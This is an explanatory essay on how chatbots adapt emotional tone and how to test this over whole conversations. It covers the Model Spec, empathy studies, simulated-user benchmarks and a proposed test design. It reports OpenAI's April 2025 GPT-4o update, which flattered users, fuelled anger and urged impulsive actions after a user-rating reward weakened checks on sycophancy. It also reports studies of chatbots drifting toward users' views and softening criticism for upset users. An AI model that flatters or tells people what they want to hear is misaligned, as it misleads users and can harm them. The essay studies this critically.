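OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the default style is "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and that the rules describe how this style can change. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, reports that the document also covers "rational optimism" and prohibits excessive sycophancy. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allows customization, but customization cannot override any principle that ranks above a "guideline".

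These rules leave developers and users a lot of room to adjust tone. They would allow any of the three replies to the grieving user. They fit the third reply to the excited user best, because it is warm but doesn't endorse the plan.

In April 2025, OpenAI broke its own rule on sycophancy with an update to GPT-4o. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

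OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company had not yet added this work to its launch process. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch.

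The episode is a strong argument against judging tone by immediate user approval, because people may give an enthusiastic reply to a bad plan a high rating long before the plan fails.

OpenAI also told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviors, which the company can train and test separately (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). The experiments on warmth and accuracy described earlier partly support this, but they also show that training for one can affect the other. Developers should therefore measure both after every change to a model's tone.

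### Why test whole conversations?

Drift is a gradual change over many replies, so a single reply can't show it. Each reply may be a reasonable response to the message before it, even though the last is very different from what the model would have written at the start. *Enjoy Your Talk* makes a similar point about models that slowly lose track of what a user wants. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) says that long conversations get little testing and warns that mirroring can create echo chambers.

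*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, reports a large drift of this kind in an experiment on opinions with 266 people. Some of them debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to oppose their view. By the end, the chatbot's position had moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. People's opinions moved by 0.87 points, hardly more than the 0.75 points in a group that only read an opposing statement. The gap between people and the chatbot halved, from 3.46 to 1.71 points.

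The chatbot started near one end of the scale, so it had much more room to move toward the user than away. Still, the result suggests a chatbot that objects to the excited user's plan in its first reply could drop most of its objections by the tenth.

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) examined how people judge empathy over whole conversations. For about four weeks, employees of a large technology company brought real tasks and problems to one of four chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. After each conversation, they rated every reply for overall empathy and for seven aspects of it, such as whether the chatbot understood their feelings, understood their goals, or remembered what they had told it. The study collected 695 conversations from 109 people, averaging ten turns each.

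Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply were rated 0.66 points lower for overall empathy on a five-point scale than those without one, after adjusting for the model, the topic and the person's characteristics. One bad reply may spoil an otherwise good conversation, but people rated the replies only after the conversation had ended, so someone already annoyed with it may have rated individual replies more harshly.

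The participants' comments show why tone alone is a poor guide. One person told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more, and the person called its empathy "superficial". Another, who felt guilty about suing a sister, received an apology and advice to see a professional. This person described the exchange as a cry for help answered with "I can't help you". Both replies contained sympathetic words, so a word list could easily have scored them as caring.

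Automatic raters may miss such problems too. In a subset of 672 conversations, GPT-4o chose the correct one of five empathy levels 48.7% of the time. A program that always answered "very good", the highest level, would have been correct 46.7% of the time, because 314 of the conversations were at that level. GPT-4o's ratings were still somewhat useful for ranking conversations, with a correlation of 0.37 with people's own ratings.

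Several tests from 2026 replace the human user with a simulated one, usually another language model. This makes it easy to repeat a conversation, but the simulated user's mood has to change believably. In pilots for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), some simulated users became hostile at once and others stayed emotionally flat. The researchers solved this by scheduling the changes in mood. For example, the simulated user expresses more blame, disdain or frustration between 40% and 60% of the way through a conversation.

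A fixed script for the simulated user would make conversations easy to compare but would ignore what the chatbot wrote. As a compromise, the simulated user in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has a set objective at certain turns but adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies. This design made repeated conversations more consistent. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient starts with everyday stress and gradually pushes the chatbot toward the limits of its role. Another model checks each reply for a breach, so the test can show whether the chatbot fails and when it first does.

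In *EmoHarbor* (2026), simulated users can leave before the 15-turn limit if the chatbot doesn't help them. One model, Doubao-Pro, became more repetitive as conversations went on. The decline may be steeper than measured, because the worst conversations tend to end early, so later averages exclude them. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tests chatbots across several sessions with 18 simulated users whose circumstances and emotions change over time. In *TEA-Bench* (2026), simulated users react to factual inconsistencies in the chatbot's previous reply, as a real person might.

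None of these simulations can show whether people follow a chatbot's tone. In the museum study, a model playing the visitors followed its partner's tone, but the real visitors showed no sign of following GPT-4o's. A chatbot tested on simulated users could therefore seem to calm people down when it only makes another language model's tone calmer. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues also call for research on real interactions rather than simulated ones.

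### A test of tone in both directions

A usable test would have two parts, one with scripted users to measure how the chatbot follows a user's emotional tone and one with real people to measure how they follow the chatbot's.

In the first part, each scripted user would work through the same task over 12 exchanges in one of three versions. The user's mood would go from neutral to sad to happy in the first version, from neutral to happy to sad in the second, and stay neutral in the third. The neutral version would show how the chatbot's tone changes during a long conversation when the user's doesn't. A model could write most of the user's messages, but the researchers should fix the wording of a few so that every chatbot answers exactly the same message at those points. They should also repeat each conversation many times.

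The analysis should separate how far the chatbot follows sadness from how far it follows happiness, since Chu and colleagues found that companion chatbots responded more strongly to positive feelings overall. If u is the valence of the user's message, with 0 as neutral, the valence of the reply is

g + a₋u when the user is sad, and g + a₊u when the user is happy

The chatbot's tone with a neutral user is g, and the slopes a₋ and a₊ measure how strongly it mirrors negative and positive moods. Suppose its replies score −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 when the user's messages score −0.8, 0 and 0.8. Then g is 0.2, a₋ is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38 and a₊ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.50. The user's average is 0 and the chatbot's is 0.23, so the baseline gap is 0.23. If a₋ rises from 0.38 near the start of conversations to 0.70 near the end, the chatbot has drifted toward matching the user's sadness.

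Scoring the opening sentence and the rest of each reply separately would then identify the policy.

| Policy | Opening follows the user | Rest of the reply follows the user |
|---|---|---|
| Match the tone | Strongly | Strongly |
| Hold a steady tone | Hardly | Hardly |
| Acknowledge, then shift | Strongly | Weakly |

This pattern would show that the tone shifts, but not whether the shift helps. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a four-point scale for one kind of shift, toward a different interpretation of the user's situation. A reply scores 1 if it accepts or ignores the user's interpretation, 2 if it asks whether there might be another, 3 if it suggests one, and 4 if it guides the user through one while still validating the feeling. A high score would be a good target when a user is convinced that a friend's late reply means the friendship is over, but a poor one for the first reply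 to a bereaved user.

To test factual consistency, the researchers would put the same question, such as whether a medicine is safe with alcohol or how many months of savings the app's creator needs, into the sad, neutral and happy versions. Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers should run the neutral version twice. If 4% of answers change between the two neutral runs and 9% change between neutral and sad, mood accounts for about 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 380 comparisons of each kind. They should also check for the softened criticism that Li and colleagues found in replies to upset users.

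In the second part, researchers would randomly assign real people to a chatbot with one of the three policies. All three versions should give the same facts and advice. The researchers should also vary the warmth of some replies at random to test whether users follow the chatbot's tone.

| Outcome | When to measure it |
|---|---|
| Valence of the user's next message | After each reply |
| Mood, and whether the user felt understood | Right after the conversation |
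| Whether the chatbot's adaptation bothered the user | Right after the conversation |
| What the user decided, for example about quitting the job | After a week |
| Loneliness, reliance on the chatbot and contact with other people | After a month or more |

For an outcome such as loneliness, about 390 people per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two policies. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, but keeping them for a month would be harder. The researchers should therefore follow up everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

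The company should decide before the test which results would block a launch. A slightly higher a₋ might be acceptable, or even welcome, if grieving users feel more understood. But a chatbot that gives sad users different medical facts should not pass, even if those users like it.
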